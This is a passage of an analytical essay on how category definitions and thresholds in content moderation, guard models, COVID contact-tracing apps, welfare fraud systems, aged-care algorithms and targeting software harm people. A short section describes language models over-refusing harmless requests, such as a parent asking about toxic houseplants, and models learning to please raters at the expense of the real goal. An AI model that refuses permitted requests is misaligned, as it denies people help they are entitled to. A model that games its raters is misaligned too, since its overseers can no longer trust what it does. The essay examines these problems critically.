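The case for narrow definitions is strongest when the category covers a lot of ordinary speech and removing that speech prevents little harm. The "shaheed" rule was a poor one by that standard. It made reporting risky where listed groups hold power, because journalists there may have to mention those groups and cannot see the list. The Board also thought the rule might work against its purpose by suppressing discussion of terrorist violence and adding to a sense of exclusion among Muslims.

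Mistakes do more harm at some steps than at others, so a company can use a broad definition to choose which images a reviewer sees, and demand more evidence before it closes an account or calls the police. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told the newspaper that most people would probably accept some false accusations in order to find abused children, but that companies then need a "robust process" for clearing the innocent. The Houston detective cleared the second father after seeing his messages to the paediatrician. Google could have accepted the same evidence on appeal without weakening its search for real abuse.

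Adjusting the threshold won't help much if the classifier can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, making a system less sensitive to a dialect spares its speakers some false accusations but leaves them less protected from abuse. Making it more sensitive does the reverse. The system needs better labels or more context to improve both.

### Harm in language models

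Developers of language models have to decide which texts are harmful and which requests their models should refuse. They usually begin with a hazard taxonomy, a list that defines kinds of harm such as violent crime, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Refusals can be broader in some categories than in others. A developer might train a model to refuse nearly all detailed questions about making nerve agents but answer most questions about knives.

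A guard model can then check each request and reply against the taxonomy. Developers train conventional guard models on examples labelled by people or other models, so changing a definition means relabelling examples and retraining. Newer classifiers take a written policy as part of their input each time they run, so a company can change a category by editing the policy.

This makes the definition easier to read and dispute, but a written policy can still be wrong. If Meta had given such a classifier its old rule on "shaheed", the classifier might have removed the complaint about the road more reliably than any moderator. The classifier may also interpret the policy differently in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen3Guard, a recent guard model, say it covers 119 languages. They also note that such models depend heavily on safety examples machine-translated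 from English. A model trained on these examples may learn English insults in Arabic translation but little about how Arabic speakers insult each other.

Developers also train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, either by showing it examples of such requests with suitable refusals or by rewarding replies that raters prefer. Rewards create a further problem if the model learns to please the raters at the expense of the real goal. A model trained mostly to refuse questions about poison may also refuse a parent who asks which houseplants are dangerous to a toddler. Researchers call this over-refusal. It resembles the error that Sabadin and colleagues describe in moderation, because the model reacts to the wording of a request rather than its purpose.

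To measure over-refusal, testers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count how many the model refuses. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose. A model that refuses 20% of these test requests may wrongly refuse a far smaller share of its users' requests, since most of those don't resemble harmful ones. The testers also have to decide which requests are harmless, so they face the same problem as the raters of social media posts.

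Researchers can compare two classifiers on the same text without knowing the correct labels, but a simple agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose two classifiers each flag 50 of the same 1,000 messages, and only 20 messages are flagged by both. They agree on 940 messages, or 94%, but 920 of those are messages that neither flags. Of the 80 messages that at least one flags, they agree on only a quarter. Both classifiers may be applying their own policies correctly, since one developer may count insults between friends as harassment and the other may not. Whether a platform blocks any of the 60 messages they disagree on then depends on which classifier it bought.

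## Deciding who counts as contagious

Contagiousness changes over time, whereas a social media post stays the same while raters argue about it. A person who catches a virus may be harmless on Monday, contagious on Thursday and harmless again two weeks later, perhaps without ever feeling ill. A system that restricts contagious people therefore has to estimate a temporary biological state, usually from indirect evidence alone, such as which phones were close together, where someone has been, or the date of a test.

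### Exposed, infected and infectious

"Contagious" can blur three conditions, each of which justifies a different response.

| Condition | Meaning | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The person has been near enough to an infectious person to catch the virus | A warning and a test |
| Infected | The virus is multiplying in the person's body | Medical care, and repeated tests |
| Infectious | The person can pass the virus on now | Isolation |

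Somebody who caught Covid-19 last night can't yet pass it on, and somebody who is recovering may still test positive after they stop being infectious. If officials could see infectiousness directly, they would need to isolate people only while it lasted. Waiting for symptoms would miss many infections, because up to around half come from people who have no symptoms at the time, according to *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021). Many governments therefore asked exposed people to stay at home in case they became infectious. The construct was a forecast, roughly "will be infectious in the next ten days", and exposure was the proxy for it.

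In the Chinese province of Hainan, officials searched location and travel records and picked out 10,871 contacts to isolate, transport or monitor, according to *Digital Contact Tracing Based on a Graph Database Algorithm for Emergency Management*. Of the 378 people they ranked as most at risk, 260 were included because of shared vehicles, 110 because of contact within a residential community and eight because of a shopping mall. The search found one patient whom conventional contact tracing had missed. Shared location is a crude proxy for exposure, because two people can use the same mall without being in the same room. Most governments that built tracing apps therefore tried to measure how close people had been.

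### From a Bluetooth signal to an alert

The NHS COVID-19 app, which launched in England and Wales in September 2020, used a system from Google and Apple called Exposure Notification. Phones with the app exchanged Bluetooth signals and estimated the distance between them from how much the signals had weakened. The estimate was rough because a body or bag in the way also weakens a signal. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app on other people's phones checked for encounters with that user.

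Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, set out the calculation. The app divided each encounter into windows of up to 30 minutes and gave each window a score:

risk score = proximity × duration × infectiousness.

Proximity carried the same weight at any distance up to one metre, and beyond that its weight fell with the square of the distance. Infectiousness was zero, standard, or high, depending on how many days separated the encounter from the infected person's first symptoms, or from their positive test if they had recorded no symptoms. High infectiousness counted two and a half times as much as standard.

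Human contact tracers usually looked for 15 minutes of contact at two metres. Ferretti and colleagues scale the score so that this much contact with someone of standard infectiousness equals 1. The app sent an alert if any single window scored more than 1.11. The table applies this scoring and alert threshold to three invented encounters.

| Encounter | Highest window | Total of all windows | Alert? |
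|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at 2 m, standard infectiousness | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 5 minutes within 1 m, high infectiousness | 3.3 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 8 hours at 3 m, standard infectiousness | 0.9 | 14.2 | No |

The third person might be an office worker who sat across the room from an infected colleague all day. Each half-hour scored just under the threshold, and the app did not add the scores together. Ferretti and colleagues later found that each point raised the chance of catching the virus and reporting it by about 0.3 percentage points. If that also holds for windows below the threshold, which the study could not observe, the office worker's chance was about 4% and the five-minute contact's about 1%. In that case, the app would have alerted only the five-minute contact, who was at lower risk. The researchers doubt that long strings of low-risk exposures drove much of the epidemic, so this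 flaw may have mattered in a few offices but less nationally.

An alert from the NHS Covid-19 app advised the user to isolate for up to ten days. BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app pings rise by over 70,000 to new record* explains that the alert had no legal force, but a phone call from a human contact tracer did.

### When isolation is worth its cost

The rule that helped the transport authority choose between a letter and a fine also applies to isolation. If p is the probability that a person is infectious, b the net benefit of restricting someone who is, and c the cost of restricting someone who isn't, isolation is worthwhile when

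p > c/(b + c).

If b is 20 times c, the cut-off is 1/21, or just under 5%. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if nearly everyone it affects is not infectious. It would be hard to accept a fine when nearly everyone fined was innocent, but one infectious person can start a chain of infections that kills someone.

Suppose the app alerts 600,000 people and 6% of them are infected. Then 36,000 people have the virus and 564,000 stay at home unnecessarily, nearly 16 for each infected person. Isolating all 600,000 is worthwhile only if the benefit of isolating an infected person is more than about 15.7 times the harm of isolating an uninfected one, so these numbers alone do not show that the rule is wrong. The answer also depends on how many infections each isolation prevents, how dangerous those infections are, and what people give up by staying at home. Ten days at home may be easy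 for a retired person with a garden but leave a bar worker without sick pay unable to pay the rent.

A rule can also be too broad even when the average risk among the people alerted is 6%. Suppose that 100,000 of them live with an infected person and 24% of this group have the virus, while the other 500,000 had a brief encounter and 2.4% of them have it. The average is still 6%. If b is 20 times c, isolating everybody produces a net gain of 156,000 (in units of c), but isolating only the household contacts produces 404,000. The brief contacts fall below the 4.8% cut-off, so isolating them does more harm than good. If b is 50 times c, the cut-off falls to about 2% and both groups should be isolated. A threshold should therefore be judged by the risk of the people just above it, which may be far below the average.

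### How many infections the app prevented

The 6% in the example comes from *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021), which estimated that this share of the people alerted in the app's first three months later reported a positive test. The figure for close contacts traced by staff was similar, at 6.9%. The share of alerted people who were infected was higher, because some infected people never took a test or never entered the result. Official survey estimates of infections were 1.5 to 3 times the number of recorded cases over the app's first year. If infections among alerted people went unrecorded at the same rate, 9% to 18% of those people were infected.

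The researchers estimated the app's effect in two ways. The first was a model that multiplied the number of alerts by the share of recipients who were infected, the share of their transmission that isolation could still prevent, how well people isolated, and the size of the chain of infections each would otherwise have started. This gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted by the end of 2020, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. The app had sent about 1.7 million alerts, or roughly six for every case averted. The weakest input was how well people isolated. In one set of surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while other surveys found adherence above 80%. The researchers assumed that isolation prevented 61% of transmission.

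The other method compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar case numbers before the launch but different numbers of app users. Its estimate was higher, at 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. Places with more users tended to be richer and more rural, and their residents may have been more careful, so the estimate may include the effects of caution as well as those of the app. The researchers adjusted for these differences as far as they could and thought the truth probably lay between the two estimates.

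An update to the app on 29 October 2020 served as a rough experiment. It lowered the risk threshold, and the number of alerts for each positive test rose 2.9 times. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the app's effect rose 2.4 to 2.8 times. The model's estimate was bound to rise with the number of alerts, but the comparison between neighbouring areas also showed a larger effect after the update. If these figures are right, alerting the additional people was nearly as useful, per person, as alerting those who met the original threshold. That is good evidence that the original threshold was too strict for that autumn.

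Christophe Fraser, who led the app's scientific advisers, is an author of all three studies, so his team was partly evaluating its own work. The studies do state their assumptions and give wide ranges, and even the lowest estimate for those three months is more than 100,000 cases.

### The "pingdemic"

Alerts reached a record 689,313 in the week to 21 July 2021, as England was lifting most restrictions. Newspapers called it the "pingdemic". Car makers said absences were affecting production, and some bar staff told the BBC that managers had ordered them to delete the app. The government let some key workers take daily tests instead of isolating.

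The alerts were still informative. Kendall and colleagues found that people who had received one were always at least twice as likely to test positive as a randomly chosen person over 16. In May 2021 they were 26 times as likely. The ratio fell that summer mainly because the virus became more common among people who had received no alert, not because the app became worse at detecting exposures.

The benefit of each alert probably fell as well. Kendall and colleagues estimate that about 7 million alerts in the app's first year averted 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. That is one hospital case for every 160 alerts. In the first three weeks of July 2021, the app sent about 1.8 million alerts and, according to the government, averted 1,600 hospitalisations, or one for every 1,150 alerts. The July figure may leave out infections that would have come later, so the comparison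 probably exaggerates the decline. Some decline is still to be expected, because vaccines reduce both the chance that a contact is infected and the harm that follows. The app was still using a threshold that its managers had lowered the previous winter, when hardly anyone was vaccinated.

On 2 August the UK government changed a different part of the definition. When someone without symptoms tested positive, the app would now alert people they had met up to two days before the test, instead of five. In its announcement, *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate* (2021), the government promised that the risk threshold would stay the same and that the app would alert just as many high-risk contacts.

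In *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact of COVID-19*, Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022) modelled an infected person without symptoms who happens to take a test at some point during the infection. If everyone used a contact-tracing app and followed its advice, alerting contacts from the previous five days would produce a 52% cut in onward transmission from the people that person had infected, compared with 32% for two days. The test date is a poor guide to when someone without symptoms became infectious, so the shorter window misses some encounters in which the person was already infectious. It misses fewer if people test often and catch their infections early.

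The government also hoped that fewer alerts would persuade people to keep the app. In the model, the two-day rule prevents more transmission if the five-day rule would drive away more than 40% of the people who would otherwise use the app and follow its advice. Leng and colleagues found little sign that the change affected people's willingness to use the app. The share of positive tests entered in the app was falling before August and kept falling afterwards, though it might have fallen faster without the change.

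The exemption that let fully vaccinated contacts in England take a laboratory test instead of isolating, which began on 16 August, had a firmer basis. Leng and colleagues assume, from studies of the Delta variant, that vaccination cut a person's chance of infection by 63% and, if they were infected, cut their onward transmission by 63%. Isolating a vaccinated contact would then prevent about 14% (0.37 × 0.37) as much transmission as isolating an unvaccinated one, but would burden that person just as much.

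LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports that the public inquiry into the pandemic later found the surge in alerts had a "direct impact on the economy". The inquiry still recommended a digital tracing tool for the whole UK, along with financial support for people who have to isolate, according to UA.News' *Covid inquiry*. Taxpayers would then cover some of the bar worker's cost of isolating, which would make the worker more likely to follow the advice.

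### What seven million alerts revealed

Ferretti and colleagues checked the definition against data on 7 million contacts whom the app alerted between April 2021 and February 2022. They linked the anonymous record of each encounter to whether the person then reported a positive test. About 240,000 did. The researchers estimated how many of these people would have caught the virus elsewhere and subtracted them.

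The risk of infection rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour of exposure for the first few hours, then more slowly for days. The median encounter lasted 40 minutes, compared with six hours for encounters that led to an infection. People exposed for at least eight hours in one day, probably members of the same household, accounted for 6% of contacts but about 40% of transmissions.

Time spent near an infected person therefore mattered more than the 15-minute rule implied. The researchers calculate that contact tracing with a one-hour threshold would have kept more than 80% of its effectiveness. Since the median encounter lasted 40 minutes, that threshold would also have spared more than half of the people alerted. Those people were, on average, less than a quarter as likely to have caught the virus from the encounter as those above the threshold. They correspond to the brief contacts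 in the earlier example, and whether they should have stayed at home depends on b and c.

Ferretti and colleagues propose an "amber" alert that would ask people at intermediate risk to take a test, giving governments an option between ten days at home and no action. They estimate that an illustrative policy of this kind could cut the social and economic cost by 30–50% with a similar effect on the epidemic. A test provides direct evidence of infection instead of a guess based on proximity, and a healthy person loses about an hour instead of a week's work.

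Better thresholds have limited benefit because the app did not record whether people met indoors, how good the ventilation was, or who was immune. The researchers tried several machine learning methods and found that exposure time and the local infection rate together predicted positive tests nearly as well as anything else they tried. Given one contact who went on to test positive and one who did not, this combination would rank the first as riskier 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reported positive tests are also an imperfect measure of infection, because someone who has just received an alert has more reason to take a test, and many infected people never reported one.

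Officials did not have these results in July 2021, since they only appeared in December 2023. But the app was already collecting the data, and Ferretti and colleagues argue that, with preparation, such an analysis could be ready within weeks of a new disease emerging.

### Red codes for bank depositors

China's health code system assigned each person a colour, shown on their phone, that determined their access to public places and services. People scanned a code at the entrance to a building or station and could go in if their own code was green. According to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, officials were supposed to give red codes only to infected people and their close contacts. This definition was broad but clearly related to disease.

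In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest or ask for their money. In June many found that their health codes had turned red. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some had arrived with a green code, which changed after officials identified them as depositors.

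Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. According to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, 446 of them had scanned a venue's code in the city. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned an image of a Zhengzhou venue code that somebody had sent them. Two senior members of the city's epidemic command, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had decided to assign the red codes, and two other officials and a data company executive had carried out the decision. The authorities punished all five.

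In England, people disagreed about how much risk of infection justified ten days at home. No threshold could have helped the Zhengzhou depositors, because the officials were not estimating risk of infection, which does not depend on having savings in a rural bank. The written definition of a red code was adequate, but the officials replaced it with another, roughly "a customer of these banks who is trying to come to Zhengzhou". That definition worked well for their actual purpose, since everyone on the list was a depositor.

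The substitution was also easier to detect than a badly placed threshold. Showing that a 15-minute rule is too broad took millions of records and a statistical model. Anyone who compared the 1,317 red codes with test results and lists of close contacts would have seen that they did not match. Even without records, the depositors noticed that people with red codes who had followed the epidemic rules and had no illness in common were all customers of the same few banks. They complained online and to journalists, and the city opened its investigation within days.

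In July, after the punishments, some depositors found their codes had turned red again. Yicai Global reported this in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* but could not establish why.

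## What happens to people once they are classified

The harm a wrong category does depends heavily on what an organisation does after it classifies someone. It can ask questions before it acts or act first, as when the red code shut depositors out of stations and shops before any official had asked whether they were ill. It can also keep the label to itself or pass it on, and decide how much power its staff have to change the result.

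### Who has to prove what

The harm from a wrong fraud flag depends partly on who has to prove the case. Suppose a benefits agency flags 1,000 people for fraud, and 400 of them cheated. If the agency has to prove each case, an honest claimant who misses its letter may come to no harm. But suppose it treats silence as guilt, and 40% of the 600 honest people don't answer in time because they have moved, are ill or no longer have the papers. The agency then penalises 240 honest people for not replying. Those who reply promptly may still be penalised, because a payslip is easier to produce than proof that they never meant to deceive anyone.

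In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before stopping their benefits. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, points out that a 1988 Act also forbids agencies to cut off anyone's benefits because of an unverified computer match. The piece argues that agencies evade these protections by sending notices that give only a code as the reason, and by hearing appeals after people have already been harmed.

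While in hospital, Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana, missed an appointment to confirm that she was still eligible for health coverage. The state's automated system ended her coverage as a result, and she won her appeal the day after she died. A missed appointment was a reasonable sign that someone might no longer qualify, but Indiana treated it as proof.

Automated systems can also keep applying a penalty after its legal basis has changed. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* summarises an investigation into Australian jobseekers who lost their benefits through automated processes. In a report subtitled "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't", the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found the cancellations unlawful.

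### How silence became fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013 and for almost two years let it issue fraud findings that no employee checked. The software compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, which could create a discrepancy, as Robodebt's averaging did.

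When the records differed, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't answer, or the answer didn't resolve the discrepancy, the software recorded fraud.

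The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, which also had to be repaid, so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000 before interest. The agency collected these debts by taking wages and tax refunds. A discrepancy is some evidence that the agency paid too much, but fraud also requires an intention to deceive, and leaving a questionnaire unread is not evidence of that.

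The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. The Contrarian gives this as the share of all MiDAS flags that were wrong, but it covers only the findings made without an employee. About 31,000 other cases involved an employee, and the agency reversed roughly 44% of those. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap. A reversal means only that the agency could not support the finding of fraud, and some of these people may have received too much by mistake. Even so, 44% is far too high for an accusation that multiplies a debt by five.

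Claimants sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million. The state had separately refunded money it had wrongly collected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover part of the cost themselves. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk that they were incorrect. Staff had labelled the past applications used to train it as correct or incorrect, and "incorrect" could include honest mistakes as well as fraud. The riskiest applications went to an employee, who did not see the reasons for their scores.

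One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. The model itself therefore harmed foreign parents by exposing them to more checks.

The authority's staff also investigated whole groups of parents whose childcare agency they suspected of fraud. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Families faced the same repayment rules however they came to the authority's attention.

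Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 in a year. The state pays €10,000 and she should pay €2,000, but she can prove she paid only €1,700. A proportionate official would reduce the benefit to €9,750, which is five-sixths of the €11,700 in accepted costs, and ask for €250 back. In cases like this, the tax authority instead reclaimed the entire benefit, here €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

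Officials could also label a parent's debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence". The label barred the parent from a payment plan based on what she could afford, and it could block a settlement of her other debts. The tax authority often applied it without looking for evidence of either. A mother who had lost a receipt could then owe a year's benefit with no manageable way to repay it.

By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, from almost 70,000 who had applied. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and those who can show greater losses can claim more. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had removed more than 2,000 of the victims' children from their homes between 2015 and 2022. It compared these families with others in similar circumstances and found no general sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more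 likely. The 2,000 removals are therefore not a count of children removed because of the scandal, though the comparison can't rule out an effect in a particular family.

A family usually had to be both selected and penalised to be ruined, so the blame can't be split into percentages between the model and the law. But we can consider what would have happened if only one of them had been different. If the authority had picked parents at random and kept its rules, it would have ruined a different set of families, with fewer foreigners among them. If it had kept the model but asked for €250, the model would still have been discriminatory, but most of the families it picked would have faced only a letter and a small bill. The law and the officials who applied it therefore account for most of the severity, while the model helped to decide who suffered. The parliamentary committee that investigated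 in 2020 criticised ministers, legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

### Labels that travel

The Dutch tax authority also kept a list of fraud signals, known as FSV, that covered about 270,000 people. An entry could begin with a tip or a request for information, and staff often failed to record how an inquiry ended. The authority shared some of this information with other public bodies, whose staff could see that a person was under suspicion but had no easy way to tell whether the suspicion was justified.

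Copying a label makes a mistake harder to correct, because each recipient has to learn of the correction. Suppose an agency passes a label to five others, and each has an 80% chance of removing it when the agency withdraws it. If they act independently, the chance that all five remove it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two thirds of the people the agency clears would still be labelled in at least one other agency's records. Recipients may also interpret the label differently. A tax clerk may write "possible fraud" to remind a colleague to look at a file, and a housing officer who has never seen the file may read it as a reason to refuse a tenancy.

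### Australia's aged-care assessments

A wrong label can also deny someone help without accusing them of anything. Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for care that lets older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding and another sets their priority in the queue. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a mistake of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

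The tool is meant to measure how much care a person needs to live well at home. The best way to measure this would be to assess many people, record the care they receive and find out which amounts lead to good results. According to the article, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support different answers implied. This is a sensible start, but experts disagree, and the tool combines 11 instruments that each have some error.

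Assessors could once correct an implausible result, but the government removed that power. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that they still help to write the care plan and approve some services, within the limits that the software has set. According to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called an assessment delegate formally decides each person's funding level but must follow the method that the rules prescribe, and so has no choice about the result.

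Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. He called the tool a "technological black box" because public information did not explain how answers became funding levels. The department had published details of the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he was not yet sure that outside experts could use them to reproduce a result.

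The department had also not checked that all human assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An override by an unqualified assessor would be less reliable.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he considered many outcomes inappropriate. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132 (59% of those they decided). Another 215 people withdrew and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% suggests that the complaints had substance, but it is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a bad result.

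The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 later assessments to improve the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. Testing the questions also does little to check the step that turns answers into money, because two people can agree about how far a woman can walk and still disagree about how many hours of help she needs.

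He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this, EconoTimes reports, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and has promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. A Senate committee has since called for an immediate change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

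A fixed method can be consistently wrong about everyone with the same condition. Social Mag describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease whom the system gave a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor may know that her condition will be much worse by then. The department's best argument against letting assessors raise a result is that money is limited and a fixed method treats applicants alike. With overrides, families who complain persuasively might get more than those who don't. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, so extra money for one person may mean a longer wait for another. Requiring written reasons for each override, and checking a sample of them, would preserve much of the consistency without making assessors approve results they believe are wrong.

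### Lavender, a disputed case

The most serious allegation of this kind is that, during the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported this in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

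According to the officers, Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. Clues included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a militant and changing phones often. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said the military began to rely on it after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that about 90% were militants.

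If that rate held for everyone marked, about 3,700 people were not militants even by the checkers' standard. That standard may have been too broad. One source said the people who trained the system had used "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. Under the laws of war, working for a government ministry does not in itself make a civilian a lawful target. If the checkers used the same loose definition, some of the 90% they counted as correct were also wrong.

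One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, because the armed groups have few or no female fighters, but not a male relative who had borrowed a militant's phone. The officers also said that the military often struck marked men at home, and that in the early weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, an attack could also kill the man's whole family, whom nobody had classified.

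The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law.

Other reporting has since supported some of the surrounding account. *The Guardian* highlighted a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described machine learning that found new militants by their similarity to known ones. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. It is therefore fairly well established that the military had software of this general kind and loosened its limits on civilian deaths. The claims of 90% accuracy and 20-second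 reviews still depend on the accounts of unnamed officers, and no independent investigator is known to have examined the system's records.

### Does a human reviewer help?

Critics of automated decisions usually ask for a person to check them. When the aged-care inquiry began, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight essential. The Robodebt Royal Commission thought removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*). But a Dutch official checked the applications the model scored as risky, and British staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand.

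Experiments show that people often defer to a machine, a tendency known as automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid missed a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, while students without the aid noticed it 97% of the time.

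Training reduces the effect without removing it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from artificial intelligence. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so these figures exaggerate how often the problem would arise in a clinic, but they show how strongly a suggestion can sway an expert who has the evidence in front of her.

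People who use these systems don't always defer to them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to show some incorrect risk scores, and the staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about the families and the authority to disagree with the score. An aged-care assessor may have the information but not the authority, while a Dutch official had more authority than the assessor but got no explanation of the score.

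A reviewer also has to ask the right question. Of the 1,000 people flagged for fraud in the example, 400 cheated. If 100 of the 600 honest people don't meet the agency's written definition, the software flagged those 100 by mistake. Suppose one reviewer checks whether each person meets the definition and is always right, while another checks whether each person actually cheated and is right four times in five.

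| Reviewer | Cheats still flagged | Honest people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Checks the definition, never wrong | 400 | 500 | 44% |
| Asks about cheating, right 80% of the time | 320 | 120 | 73% |

The perfect reviewer clears only the 100 honest people who were misclassified, because the other 500 meet the definition. The fallible reviewer clears 480 honest people but also lets 80 cheats go. An agency might accept that before imposing a ruinous penalty, but not before sending a letter.

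Giving reviewers more freedom is also risky because they may use it unevenly. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. People were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, though, participants were more likely to follow a negative assessment when it concerned someone from an ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear among civil servants, possibly because the benefits scandal had made them wary. An agency that allows overrides therefore needs to record who receives them as well as why.

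## When a classification shapes the data used to check it

An agency can use records of what happens to the people it classifies to check its categories and retrain its software, but the records are a poor check if the classification helped to produce them. Officials may watch flagged people more closely and so find more wrongdoing among them. They may learn outcomes only for the people they acted on. The label may also change how people behave or see themselves.

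### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. Past police records happen to show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. The police send patrols in proportion to the records, and record only the crimes that patrols find. Next month they send out 100 patrols, 60 to North and 40 to South, and each finds one crime. The records now show 120 crimes in North and 80 in South. North still has 60% of the recorded crimes, so it gets 60% of the following month's patrols.

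The police could continue this way for decades without discovering that the districts are equal. An analyst who tested the software against each new month's records would find it accurate, because it forecasts a 60–40 split and the patrols then produce that split in the records.

In reality, luck affects what patrols find. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a single officer who visits one district a day, chosen at random in proportion to past records. If the records stand at n for North and m for South, the next recorded crime comes from North with probability n/(n + m). North's expected share after that crime is

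[n + n/(n + m)] / (n + m + 1) = n/(n + m),

which is the share it had before. The share that North eventually settles at is a random draw from a distribution called Beta(n, m). With starting records of 60 and 40, it will fall between 50% and 70% about 95% of the time. With starting records of 6 and 4, early luck matters more, and there is a one in four chance that South ends up with more patrols than North. Either way, the result depends on the old records and on luck, and the police never learn that crime is equal.

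### Unequal crime, and a correction

In a model by Ensign and colleagues, all patrols eventually go to the district with more crime, even if the difference is slight. For example, if an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district should get 52.4% of the visits for patrols to match crime. It ends up with all of them because each visit there is slightly more likely to add a record, and each record brings more visits.

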